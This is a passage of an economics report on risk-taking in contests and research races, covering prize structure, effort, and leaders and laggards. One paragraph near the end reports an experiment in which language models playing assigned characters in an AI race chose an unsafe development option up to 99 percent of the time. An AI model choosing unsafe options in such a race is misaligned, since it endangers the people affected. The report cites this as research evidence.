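### Entry and scaling

Fang and colleagues proved that adding contestants without adding prizes always increases the dispersion of results, whatever the original prizes. The new distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the old one, and the highest possible result also rises.

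With only two prize levels, one for winners and one for losers, entry also makes results more positively skewed, but with three or more levels it might not. In one counterexample, eight contestants compete for two large prizes and five smaller ones, and the last gets nothing. Adding a ninth contestant spreads out the poor results as well as the good ones, and the distribution does not become more skewed.

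Scaling, which adds contestants and prizes in proportion, also increases dispersion but does not change the range of results. When all winners receive the same prize, the highest result anyone aims for is the average divided by the proportion of contestants who win. This maximum is twice the average both with one winner among two contestants and with 100 winners among 200, but in the larger contest more of the results fall near the two ends of the range.

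To see why, suppose that 200 contestants competed for 100 prizes and each drew a result evenly between 0 and 2. The cut-off for a prize would almost always be close to 1. A contestant with a five-in-six chance of 1.2 and a one-in-six chance of 0 would win about 83 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Many contestants would do the same, so a result slightly above 1 would no longer be so safe. In equilibrium, few results fall near 1 and most are close to 0 or 2. The variance is about 0.92, compared with 0.33 in the contest of two.

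Adding contestants raises the variance of each contestant's result much more when the number of prizes stays the same. If a contest between two people for one prize grows to 20 people and ten prizes, the variance rises from 0.33 to 0.75. With 20 people and still only one prize, it rises to 9.26, and the highest possible result goes from 2 to 20.

### No jump at one half

The jump from no risk to maximum risk disappears when contestants can choose any odds.

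Suppose 15 contestants compete for ten prizes and all score 1. Ties are broken at random, so each wins a prize two-thirds of the time. A symmetric gamble would put a contestant above the others only half the time, so she would win less often. But if she can take a 99 percent chance of 1.01 and a 1 percent chance of 0, she wins 99 percent of the time. Playing safe is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Maximum risk isn't one either, because raising a score that already beats everyone else's doesn't improve the chance of winning.

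The table shows the equilibrium for ten equal prizes and an average result of 1.

| Contestants | Best choice if gambles must be symmetric | Variance with any odds | Highest possible result | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | no risk | 0.35 | 1.5 | negative |
| 19 | no risk | 0.67 | 1.9 | negative |
| 21 | maximum risk | 0.83 | 2.1 | positive |
| 200 | maximum risk | 15.6 | 20 | positive |

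Only the sign of the gambles' skewness changes when the share of contestants who win passes one half. When most contestants win, each accepts a small chance of a very bad result to make an adequate one more likely, whereas when few win, each accepts a large chance of a poor result for a small chance of an excellent one.

### Steeper prizes

Fang and colleagues call prizes convex if the increase in prize from one rank to the next never shrinks as rank improves, and grows at least once. More convex prizes increase dispersion and skewness. The table gives the paper's predictions for four contestants who share 400 units of prize money, scaled so that the average result is 1.

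| Prizes, from last place to first | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 1.29 | +1.06 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 0.69 | +0.64 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 0.21 | −0.58 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 0.14 | −1.06 |

Making prizes more equal can lead contestants to take bigger gambles, though. If the prizes are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the organiser moves 0.75 from the top prize to the bottom one, the variance of contestants' gambles rises from 0.33 to about 0.40. Last place now pays almost as much as third, so contestants have less to lose from a failed gamble.

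An organiser may want the extra risk. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, found that giving the whole prize to the winner always maximises the expected best result. If the organiser instead cares about the fifth-best of ten results and contestants gamble at fair odds, the best scheme pays the top seven equally.

### How much depends on the assumptions

If one of two contestants averages 2 and the other averages 1, then in equilibrium the stronger one's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4. The weaker one scores 0 half the time and otherwise draws from the same range. The weaker one wins a quarter of the contests, and the variance of their score is 1.67, five times what it would be against an equal. The stronger contestant's spread, relative to their average, is the same as in an equal contest. A gap in ability can therefore lead the weaker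 contestant to gamble more even when the number of competitors stays the same. *Gambling in contests with random initial law* (Feng and Hobson, 2016) analyses contests in which starting positions can also differ by luck.

The formula assumes that contestants' results are independent. If all nine rivals in a field of ten bet on the same technology, they succeed or fail together, so a contestant who beats one beats them all. Suppose the rivals follow the equilibrium strategy but always get identical results. A contestant who plays safe and scores 1 then wins 77 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when results are independent. Ten companies with the same plan may therefore have less reason to gamble than the formula suggests.

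The model does not allow results below zero. This suits a fund whose investors can lose only what they put in, or an exam on which the lowest mark is zero. If results could fall to −9, three contestants who average 1 would take gambles with results as high as 21, and the variance would be 80 instead of 0.8. With no floor, the gambles would have no limit and there would be no equilibrium. The size of the possible loss may therefore matter more than the number of contestants.

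A contestant who can keep making small fair bets, and stop whenever she chooses, can arrange any fair odds she likes. To turn a sure 1 into a one-in-five chance of 5, she keeps betting until she has either 5 or nothing. *Gambling in contests* (Seel and Strack, 2013) uses this idea to model a winner-take-all contest in which each of n players sees only her own fortune and must stop if it reaches zero.

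Nutz and Zhang's contest also allows bets that lose money on average. Expected losses are largest when the bets are moderately unfavourable, because contestants still gamble a great deal on these but give up sooner on very bad ones. Losses also grow with the number of rivals. Suppose a player who tries to double her money before going broke succeeds 45 percent of the time. By their formula, two players who each start with 1 end with 0.97 on average, while ten players end with 0.76. They also found that when bets are favourable, more unequal prizes don't always increase dispersion.

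Some contestants face a maximum score as well as a minimum. If nobody can score above 4, the equilibrium for an average of 1 holds with up to four contestants. With five, they would want to reach 5, so some would have to settle for exactly 4 and risk a tie. In other settings, longer odds may be available but costly. *Distributional Competition* (2026) drops the fixed average and lets contestants choose any distribution of results at a cost.

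## Effort, the cost of gambling, and when extra rivals reduce it

A figure skater who adds a difficult jump to her routine has to practise more and accept a higher chance of falling. Most contestants choose how hard to work as well as how much risk to take, and many long shots take time or money whether or not they succeed. In most of the models above, each contestant's average result is fixed and gambling takes no time or money. If contestants can work less, or refuse a gamble that requires too much time or money, extra rivals can make gambles smaller or less common.

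### Luck weakens the reward for work

*Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models two contestants who choose both the average and the spread of their results, with no penalty for increasing the spread. In equilibrium, they take as much risk and do as little work as they can.

Lazear and Rosen's condition for effort shows why. If each contestant's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the condition becomes

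C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) / (2σ√π).

More spread therefore reduces the value of a small lead and of the work that produces it. For the two workers who compete for prizes of $110 and $90, one more widget raises the chance of winning by five percentage points when σ is about 5.6, so it is worth $1. Suppose that making x widgets more than in a normal week takes effort that a worker values at x²/20 dollars. Each worker then makes ten extra widgets, at a cost of $5, and is left with $95 on average. If both double their spread, an extra widget is worth only $0.50 to them, so each makes five extra widgets and is left with $98.75. Each still wins half the time, but the employer gets fewer widgets for the same prizes.

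If the workers see each other's choice of spread before deciding how hard to work, a worker gains by increasing spread even if the other doesn't. When only one doubles it, both cut back to about six extra widgets and are left with about $98 each. If they can't see each other's choices, a worker can take a huge gamble and do no extra work. Against a rival who makes ten extra widgets, a worker who makes none but has a standard deviation of 100 wins 46 percent of the time and averages $99.20. As long as spread is free and unlimited, any positive level of effort gives workers a reason to do this.

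People only partly behave as Hvide's model predicts. *Grind or Gamble* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) describes a laboratory test of the model by Petra Nieken, in which pairs of subjects first chose low or high variance and then chose their effort. Subjects who had chosen high variance worked less, as predicted. But about half of all subjects still chose low variance after 27 rounds, and subjects seemed to adjust their effort to their own risk and ignore their opponent's.

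Hvide's remedy is to give the prize to the most moderate result instead of the highest. Suppose the prize goes to whoever lands closer to 12 extra widgets. Overshooting now counts against a worker as much as falling short by the same amount. The worker who does no extra work and takes the huge gamble wins about 4 percent of the time against the hard-working rival, instead of 46 percent. If the target is a little above what the contestants produce, working harder still improves their chances, because it brings them closer to the target. The scheme would suit an employer who wants steady output much better than one who wants a breakthrough.

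Extra luck does not always discourage work. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, show that variance is the wrong measure of the noise that lowers effort. Suppose a worker's luck has a standard deviation of 2.8 in nine weeks out of ten and 30 in the tenth. The variance is about three times as high as when the standard deviation was 5.6 every week. Yet an extra widget now raises the chance of beating an equal rival by about eight percentage points instead of five, because most weeks' contests are closer than before. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, find that players who overestimate their own ability may take less risk than players who judge it correctly, and may work harder when they take less risk.

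Hvide's contest has only two contestants, so it shows how risk affects effort but not how extra rivals do. Extra rivals can weaken the incentive to work even if nobody changes how much risk they take. With normally distributed luck and one top prize, an extra widget raises a worker's chance of winning by five percentage points in a field of two or three, by 4.1 in a field of five and by 2.7 in a field of ten. In the example above, a field of ten would cut each worker's extra output from ten widgets to about five and a half.

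### Paying for spread, and a penalty for coming last

In *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks* (Gilpatric, 2009), contestants bear a cost if they increase the spread of their results. They still do so in winner-take-all contests, which is wasteful if the organiser cares about total output. The organiser can prevent this by adding a penalty for ranking last to the prize for first place.

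The penalty needs at least three contestants, because with two the loser is always last. Andersson and colleagues work through the case of three whose luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −(50 + σ) and 50 + σ, where σ is the extra spread a contestant has bought. Let W be the gap between the first and second prizes and L the gap between the second and third. The conditions for effort and for spread are

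C′(μ) = (W + L) / (2(50 + σ)) and C′(σ) = (W − L) / (6(50 + σ)).

Effort makes first place more likely and last place less likely, so widening either the gap between the first and middle prizes (W) or the gap between the middle and last prizes (L) strengthens the incentive for effort. Extra spread makes first and last place more likely by equal amounts, so W encourages it and L discourages it. If W equals L, these effects cancel and nobody has a reason to increase spread. The organiser can then raise or lower effort by changing both gaps together. An organiser who wants some risk, as in a research contest, can set L a little below W.

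Andersson and colleagues tested this with 237 subjects in groups of three, who could spend money to raise their average, their spread or both. Each group competed for a total of 360 Danish crowns under four prize schemes.

| Prizes for first, second and third | Effort predicted | Effort observed | Spread predicted | Spread observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
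| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

Subjects bought the most spread when the winner took everything, as the model predicts, but the differences between schemes were much smaller than predicted. The single prize didn't produce significantly more effort than the second and third schemes. Subjects bought less spread as they gained experience. Those who spent the most on effort also tended to spend the most on spread, so an organiser who excluded the biggest risk-takers might also lose the people who put in the most effort.

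All the groups had three members, so the experiment shows the effect of prizes but not of group size. In a different experiment on effort, *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last* (2015), contracts that both rewarded the top and punished the bottom produced the most effort, especially in larger groups.

The two conditions extend to n contestants competing for a single prize. With this kind of luck, the reward for effort does not depend on n. The reward for spread is (n − 2)/n times the reward for effort, so it is zero with two contestants, a third of the reward for effort with three, and 80 percent of it with ten. Up to a point, extra rivals therefore lead contestants to take more risk even though it costs money.

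But each contestant's average share of the prize shrinks as the field grows. With the experiment's costs and a prize of 360 crowns, under the conditions for a field of ten, each contestant would spend about 33 crowns on effort and 21 on spread but win only 36 on average. Anyone would do better by spending nothing, so ten contestants can't all behave this way, and some must cut back or give up. Economists call this discouragement. It can limit gambling in a crowded contest, and entrants to real design contests sometimes drop out in the same way.

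### A floor under the results

The worker with a standard deviation of 100 could take so much risk only because the model allowed results far below zero. In an early version of *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2022) attribute Hvide's conclusion to this lack of a lower limit on results. In their contest, each of n players chooses an effort x at a cost c(x) and can then add any fair gamble at no further cost, as long as the result can't fall below zero.

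For a given effort, the players gamble as they do when their averages are fixed, so each one's chance of winning a single prize is again a straight line in her result. One more unit of effort adds 1/(nx) to that chance, whatever gamble goes with it. If the prize is worth 1, she works until c′(x) = 1/(nx), or

x · c′(x) = 1/n.

If each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, this has one solution, which falls as players join. Players then gamble from a lower starting point. The table shows the results for a cost of x², where each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and a cost of x, where every unit costs the same.

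| Players | Effort each (cost x²) | Variance | Expected best result | Effort each (cost x) | Variance | Expected best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.133 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.089 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.178 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.213 | 1.18 | 0.10 | 0.043 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.231 | 1.62 | 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.51 |

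When each contestant's average was fixed, going from two contestants to 20 multiplied the variance by 28. With a cost of x², it multiplies the variance by less than three. With a cost of x, the variance rises slightly with the third contestant and then falls, and the best result gets worse with each added contestant. The highest result anyone aims for stays at 1 regardless of the number of contestants. Relative to each contestant's average, the gambles are as extreme as when the average was fixed, but the average is now so small that their highest results are lower. So whether more rivals lead to more extreme gambles can depend on whether the spread is measured in absolute terms or relative to the average.

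Free gambling can also make people work harder. If players can't gamble, any predictable effort loses to a slightly higher one, so they randomise their effort. That is wasteful when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. With a cost of x², an even chance of exerting effort 0 or 1 costs 0.5 on average, while a steady effort of 0.5 costs only 0.25. Gambling lets players work steadily and randomise their results instead. But it also lets them make up for low effort with a bigger gamble, and when there are few competitors this second effect can outweigh the first.

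With a cost of x², two players average 0.67 units of effort without gambling and 0.50 with it, while ten players average 0.18 without it and 0.22 with it. Kim and colleagues say gambling starts to raise effort at five players, but their formulas still give slightly more effort without gambling at five (0.33 against 0.32), and gambling first raises effort at six. They proved that for any cost function of this general shape, gambling raises effort once there are enough players.

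Effort depends heavily on the lowest result a player can get. If this floor is L, the condition for effort x becomes (x − L) · c′(x) = 1/n. For two players with a cost of x², effort is 0.50 when the floor is 0, 0.21 when it is −1 and 0.025 when it is −10. With no floor, effort is zero for any number of players, which extends Hvide's result beyond two. Raising the floor to about 0.35 increases effort to 0.71, at which point players gain nothing on average by competing. If the organiser instead keeps the floor at zero and withholds the prize from anyone who scores below a minimum, effort falls as the minimum rises, because a player below it can gamble to reach it.

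In a later version of *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) ask how to split a fixed sum of prize money to get the most effort. Without gambling, the answer depends on how the cost of effort rises. Three players with a cost of x² average 0.50 units of effort if the winner takes everything and 0.56 if the top two split the money. With free gambling, they average 0.41 under either scheme, because gambling makes a player's expected prize rise with effort along the same straight line however the money is split. A single prize produces strictly more effort than any other scheme with free gambling if each extra unit of effort costs less than the last, or if costs first rise faster and then slower (or the reverse). Winner-take-all is therefore at least as good as any alternative for all these kinds of cost when gambling is free.

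The result depends on gambling being free. If wider gambles cost more, and each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, Kim and colleagues expect the order to reverse, with a single prize producing the least effort and equal prizes for everyone but the last player producing the most. If it costs money to reduce risk, a single prize is strictly best.

Hvide's and Gilpatric's assumptions suit different industries because the cost of changing spread varies. A fund manager can buy a volatile share as easily as a stable one, so gambling is close to free. A designer who wants more spread has to spend time finding an original idea, and a factory that wants fewer defects has to pay to reduce spread. Anyone who applies these models therefore first has to find out what the gamble costs.

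### When a gamble costs money and rivals share the prize

The following example is original to this report. A prize is worth 1. Each contestant either stays out, which pays 0, or takes a gamble that costs 0.3 and succeeds half the time. Those who succeed split the prize equally.

A lone contestant always gambles, because the expected gain is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Two contestants also both gamble. Each wins the whole prize one time in four and half of it one time in four, for an expected prize of 0.375, or 0.075 after the cost. If three all gamble, each expects to win only 0.292, slightly less than the 0.3 cost of gambling. With three or more contestants, the symmetric equilibrium is therefore a mixed strategy.

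Suppose each of n contestants gambles with probability p. They must be indifferent between gambling and staying out, so on average they win exactly what they spend. Together they win 1 whenever at least one gamble succeeds, and together they spend 0.3 on each of np gambles. Therefore

1 − (1 − p/2)ⁿ = 0.3np.

| Contestants | Chance that each one gambles | Average number of gamblers | Chance that at least one gambles | Chance that at least one succeeds |
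|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 95% | 2.9 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 5 | 52% | 2.6 | 97% | 78% |
| 10 | 24% | 2.4 | 94% | 72% |
| Very many | near 0 | 2.3 | about 90% | 68% |

Once there are three contestants, each additional one makes it slightly less likely that anyone gambles and that anyone succeeds, much as extra witnesses to a crime made it less likely that anyone called the police.

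The size of the fall depends on the cost of gambling. At a cost of 0.4, the chance that at least one contestant gambles drops from 100 percent with one contestant to 96 percent with two and about 60 percent with very many. At a cost of 0.1, it stays above 99.9 percent for any number of contestants.

In the contest between safe and novel designs, extra rivals made gambling more attractive. The safe plan competed for the same prize, so newcomers reduced the value of both plans, but the safe plan's value fell faster. Here a contestant who stays out gets 0 however many rivals there are, so newcomers reduce only the value of the gamble. To predict the effect of another rival, it helps to ask whether the newcomer reduces what a contestant gets if she doesn't gamble.

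Both forces can operate in the same contest, such as one where the novel design succeeds one time in five, beats every safe design when it does, and now costs 0.05 to build. With six contestants, nobody builds it. With seven, each builds it with probability 11 percent, rising to 61 percent with ten and about 84 percent with 20. In larger fields the cost begins to dominate, and the probability falls to 39 percent with 50 contestants and 20 percent with 100, because the prize can cover the building costs of only about 20 gamblers. Comparing fields of seven and 20 would therefore suggest that competition encourages gambling, while comparing fields of 20 and 100 would suggest the reverse. In this contest, though, the chance that at least one contestant gambles stays close to 100 percent in every field of ten or more.

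The declines in the table also depend on everyone using the same mixed strategy. When gambling costs 0.3, there are other equilibria in which exactly two contestants always gamble and everyone else stays out. Each of the two expects to gain 0.075, so neither wants to stop, and a third gambler would lose money on average. The chance that someone gambles is then 100 percent and the chance that someone succeeds is 75 percent, whether there are two contestants or 2,000.

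Contestants could reach this outcome if they decided one after another in public. The first two would gamble, and the rest would see that gambling was no longer worthwhile. If they all decided simultaneously and in secret, they would have no way to know which two should gamble, and the mixed strategy would be a better guess at what they would do.

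## Leaders, laggards and different paths in research races

In most of the models above, contestants choose their gambles before anyone knows who is ahead. Companies in a research race often have a rough idea of their position and can change plans along the way. A company that has fallen behind may want to gamble even against a single rival, because a safe plan would keep it behind. Economists have studied this mostly in races between two companies, so their results describe how being ahead or behind affects risk-taking, but not how extra rivals affect it.

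### An endless race between two firms

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*, analysed an endless race in which two firms repeatedly choose between a low-variance and a high-variance way of moving forward. He gave sufficient conditions for the leader to choose low variance and the laggard high variance, much as a losing sports team takes risks because it has nothing to lose.

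In an invented race between two firms, a safe plan moves a firm forward one step each round, while a gamble moves it two steps half the time and otherwise none. The firm in front earns 1 per round and the other earns nothing. If they are level, each earns 0.5. Both firms value next round's earnings at 80 percent of this round's.

If both play safe, the gap never changes and the laggard earns nothing forever. If only the laggard gambles, the gap shrinks or grows by one step with equal chances. Let a firm's value be its average earnings per round, with later rounds counting for less. Then

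value now = 0.2 × earnings this round + 0.8 × average value after the next move.

Each firm has a value of 0.5 when the two are level. Solving the equation for the other positions gives the laggard 0.25 when it is one step behind, and this value halves with each further step. The leader's value is 1 minus the laggard's, so a one-step lead gives it 0.75.

A laggard one step behind gains 0.25 by catching up and loses only 0.125 by falling another step back, so it gambles. The leader would gain only 0.125 from moving another step ahead and would lose 0.25 if the laggard caught up, so it plays safe.

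The laggard would gamble even at much worse odds. If the gamble succeeded only 30 percent of the time, it would move the laggard 0.6 steps per round on average, compared with one step for the safe plan. The laggard would fall further behind on average, but it would still gamble because its value would be 0.14 instead of zero.

The leader's caution depends on how profits rise with the lead. In the equation above, a firm that earns more now than its long-run value will be worse off on average once the gap moves, so it wants the gap to stay the same, while a firm that earns less than its long-run value wants the gap to move. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) gives several conditions under which the leader wants the gap to stay the same and the laggard wants it to move, when the two firms' profits always add up to the same total. One is that the leader already earns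 the maximum, as in the example. Another is that firms care mainly about the present and each extra step of lead adds less profit than the one before. A third is that firms care a great deal about the future and whoever leads earns more than half. The paper is about the choice of research path, but the argument also applies to variance, because both choices affect how much the gap moves.

The pattern can reverse when none of these conditions holds. Suppose a one-step lead earns 0.55, a two-step lead earns 1, and the firms care only about the next round. A leader one step ahead would get 0.55 by playing safe and an average of 0.75 by gambling, while the laggard would get 0.45 by playing safe and an average of 0.25 by gambling. The leader therefore gambles and the laggard doesn't. A patient enough leader would play safe, because leads come and go and 0.55 is more than a firm earns on average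 in the long run.

### When both firms gamble

Anderson and Cabral's *Go for broke or play it safe?* (2007) moved the race to continuous time. Two players jointly control how much the gap between them varies, but not its average movement. Each continuously earns a profit that depends on the gap. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and gamble when they are far enough behind. Under a simple condition, both gamble when neither is too far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

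The reason both might gamble appears in the continuous-time version of the value equation,

v(x) = u(x) + (σ² / 2r) · v″(x),

where x is the gap, u is the player's current profit, v is its long-run value, σ² is the variance of the gap and r is the discount rate. A player wants more variance where v curves upward, which happens exactly where v is greater than u. For both players to want more variance, their combined long-run value must exceed their combined current profit. They must therefore expect to earn more in total once one of them pulls ahead.

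Price competition can make two level firms prefer a gamble to staying level. Suppose they undercut each other and earn 0.2 each, while a firm with a clear lead would earn 1 and its rival nothing. A gamble that gives each firm an even chance of taking the lead is worth 0.5 on average, more than the 0.2 each earns by staying level.

If two players' gains and losses always cancel, they can't both benefit from a more volatile race. Barilla and Gonçalves (2023), in *The Dynamics of Instability*, proved this for two rivals, such as political parties or countries with a border dispute, who can spend resources to make the division between them more volatile. At any moment, at most one of them creates instability, and it is the one disadvantaged by the current division. The worse its position, the more instability it creates, because a player can't end up with less than nothing. When the division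 is moderate, neither creates any.

Continuing a race can also cost money. In Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), two contestants pay to stay in the race, and the leader may win the prize at any moment. The follower gambles, however poor the average return, until the gap becomes too large, and then quits. A larger prize keeps it in the race longer, and a worse gamble makes it quit sooner. If it could not gamble, it would quit as soon as it fell slightly behind.

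Liu also found a case in which the leader gambles. The risky plan is slightly better than the safe one on average, but not by enough to justify the risk if there were no rival. When the follower is close to quitting, the leader takes the risk because a lucky jump would drive the follower out and end the contest, while an unlucky one would still leave the leader well ahead.

*Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback* (Lee and Wang, 2012) also predicts that leaders as well as trailers will sometimes gamble in two-person tournaments. In the paper's laboratory experiment, players followed the model's predictions 78 percent of the time.

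### Choosing a different path

A laggard can also try to catch up by working on something different. In Cabral's 2000 model, two firms with fixed research budgets choose between two paths in every round. His example is two laboratories trying different ceramics to make a better superconductor. If both choose the same material, it works for both or for neither, so the gap stays the same. The laggard can close the gap only by trying a material that the leader isn't using.

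Suppose the laggard is one step behind with one round left. Material A works half the time and material B works 40 percent of the time. If the leader uses A and the laggard uses B, the laggard catches up when B works and A fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of the time. If they swap materials, the laggard catches up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the time. If they use the same material, the laggard never catches up, because the material either works for both or fails for both.

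The leader wants to match the laggard's choice, and the laggard wants to avoid the leader's, so each has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the leader uses the better material 60 percent of the time and the laggard uses it 40 percent of the time. The laggard then catches up 12 percent of the time whichever material it picks. It gives up some average progress to differ from the leader, so the expected gap grows slightly.

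Cabral proved that the same thing happens in the endless race when the leader is far enough ahead and the two paths are almost equally promising. He calls the growing gap increasing dominance. Both firms spend the same amount, and the gap grows because the laggard picks the worse path more often. In most earlier models, it grew because the leader worked harder. The result also holds with more than two paths, and when firms on the same path have similar but not identical outcomes.

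The paths need to be close in quality because the laggard can also lose by falling further behind. Suppose one material works 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. If the leader uses the better one and the laggard the worse one, the laggard catches up 1 percent of the time and falls another step behind 81 percent of the time. If each step back reduces its profits, it may do better to copy the leader.

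Gaba and colleagues found that in contests with few winners, taking a different approach from rivals can help even when nobody is behind. Suppose that half the variance in each contestant's result comes from a shared technology and half from her own luck, and that both are normally distributed. One contestant can switch to a separate technology that gives results with the same average and variance.

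| Contestants | Chance of winning with the shared technology | Chance of winning with a separate one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 20% | 29% |
| 10 | 10% | 21% |

When all contestants use the same technology, its good or bad luck affects them equally and cancels out. A contestant who switches to a different one does much better than the others when the shared technology disappoints and much worse when it succeeds. Switching improves her chance of winning as much as staying and multiplying the spread of her own luck by √3, or about 1.7. Between two equal contestants, neither switching nor increasing the spread changes the chance of winning. In Cabral's two-firm race, choosing a different path helps only because one firm is already behind.

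### What extra firms might change

The races between leaders and laggards described above all have two players, so they don't directly show how the number of competitors affects strategy. Cabral warns that the two-player assumption is "quite important" and compares his model with sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader's best strategy is to copy the boat behind. With more boats, the best strategy is much more complicated, and he suspects that the same is true of research races.

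The rest of this subsection is inference from the two-player results, and the examples are invented. With more firms in the race, more of them will probably be behind, since only one can be in front. Suppose one firm is a step ahead of all the others with one round left. A safe plan moves a firm one step. A gamble moves it two steps 40 percent of the time and otherwise none. Firms that tie for first place share the prize.

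The laggards all gamble because they have little or no chance otherwise. With n firms in the race, the leader's expected share of the prize is (1 − 0.6ⁿ) / (0.4n) if it plays safe and 0.4 + 0.6ⁿ if it gambles.

| Firms | Leader's share if it plays safe | Leader's share if it gambles | Firms that gamble | Chance that a laggard's gamble succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 76% | 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% | 2 | 64% |
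| 4 | 54% | 53% | 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 46% | 48% | 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 25% | 41% | 10 | 99% |

The leader's best plan against one rival is to play safe and hope the rival fails. With four rivals, at least one will probably catch up, so the leader does better by gambling to stay ahead. At least one firm gambles in every row, however many firms compete. Adding firms raises the number that gamble and the chance that at least one gamble succeeds.

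This reasoning has limits. If staying in the race costs money, some of the extra laggards may quit, as Liu's follower does. In many older patent-race models, no firm is ahead of another, because a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now, as Balmaceda (2025) points out in *Competition and Sequential Research and Development*. And in some cases in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up.

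There is a little experimental evidence on how people and language models respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind a single competitor chose a faster but unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models raced in groups of more than two, and the characters they were assigned to play affected their choices much more than their rank did. Leaders chose the unsafe option 3 percent of the time with one set of characters and 99 percent with another.

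Extra firms would probably also leave fewer paths unexplored. Suppose three research paths succeed independently, with chances of 50, 30 and 10 percent. All the firms on a path succeed or fail together, and the successful firms split the prize. Each firm picks its best path given the others' choices.

| Firms | On the 50% path | On the 30% path | On the 10% path | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
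| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 65% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 65% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 65% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 68.5% |

The third firm would expect a sixth of the prize if it joined the other two on the best path. It expects a fifth on the path with a 30 percent chance of success, because it sometimes wins alone. No firm tries the path with a 10 percent chance until there are 15 firms. Most new firms choose a path that others are already on, but competition pushes a few towards longer odds. As the race grows, the share of firms on the two less promising paths rises and falls, but the lowest chance of success that any firm accepts never rises.

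### Which projects the market chooses

Competing firms may choose a different set of projects from the one that a society seeking a discovery would prefer. Klette and de Meza raised part of this issue in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?* (1986), and Dasgupta and Maskin studied the mix of projects in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987).

The race with three paths shows how firms can choose projects that are too similar. With two firms, both take the 50 percent path, and the chance of a discovery is 50 percent. If one of them moved to the 30 percent path, that chance would rise to 65 percent, but the firm's own expected share of the prize would fall from 25 to 22.5 percent. Staying gives the firm half of a prize that its rival would otherwise have won alone, which benefits no one else.

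Firms can also take too much risk. Suppose four firms race for a patent. A safe plan delivers the invention in five years. A gamble has a 40 percent chance of delivering it in four years and otherwise takes 12. All four firms gamble, which gives each a 25 percent chance of winning. A firm that switched to the safe plan would win only if the other three gambles failed, which happens 21.6 percent of the time. The invention then arrives after 5.04 years on average, slightly later than if all four had chosen the safe plan.

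Society does best when three firms gamble and one plays safe, which cuts the average time to invention to 4.22 years, but no firm wants to be the safe one. With ten firms the problem nearly disappears because, although all ten still gamble, they almost never all fail. The invention arrives after 4.05 years on average, compared with 4.01 if one of them played safe. So extra firms can encourage each one to take risks that are bad for society when there are only a few firms, but can also make those risks less harmful when there are many.

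In *The road not taken*, Letina (2016) proved results directly about the number of firms. His starting point was a proposed merger between the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the US Department of Justice blocked in 1998. The merger would have cut the suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems from three to two, and officials worried that fewer firms would try fewer approaches to innovation.

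In his main model, several identical firms choose which research projects to develop. Exactly one project will work, and each is equally likely to be that one. Some projects cost more than others. The firms that developed the right one then compete to sell the new product, and the rest can't compete with them.

Suppose there are ten projects, one of which will lead to a new product. A firm earns 100 if it alone has the new product, 30 if two firms have it, and 15 if three do. If nobody develops the right project, the old market continues, and each firm earns 10 if there are three firms or 20 if there are two. With three firms, the only developer of a project has a one-in-ten chance of earning 100 instead of 10, so developing it is worth up to 9. With two firms it is worth up to 8, because each firm earns more from the old product and so gains less by replacing it.

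| Cost of the project | Developers when there are three firms | Developers when there are two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 to 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 9 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a merger ends both the third attempt at the cheapest projects and the only attempt at those that cost between 8 and 9. Letina proved that, in general, the variety of projects and duplication both fall or stay the same when there are fewer firms. However, a merger that makes the firms more efficient can increase variety.

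Fiercer competition between the same number of firms has a different effect: it increases variety but reduces duplication. Suppose a price war among the three firms cuts their profits in the old market from 10 to 4 each, and the profits of two firms that share the new product from 30 to 20 each. Being the only developer is now worth up to 9.6 instead of 9, and being the second is worth up to 2 instead of 3. Total spending on research can rise or fall.

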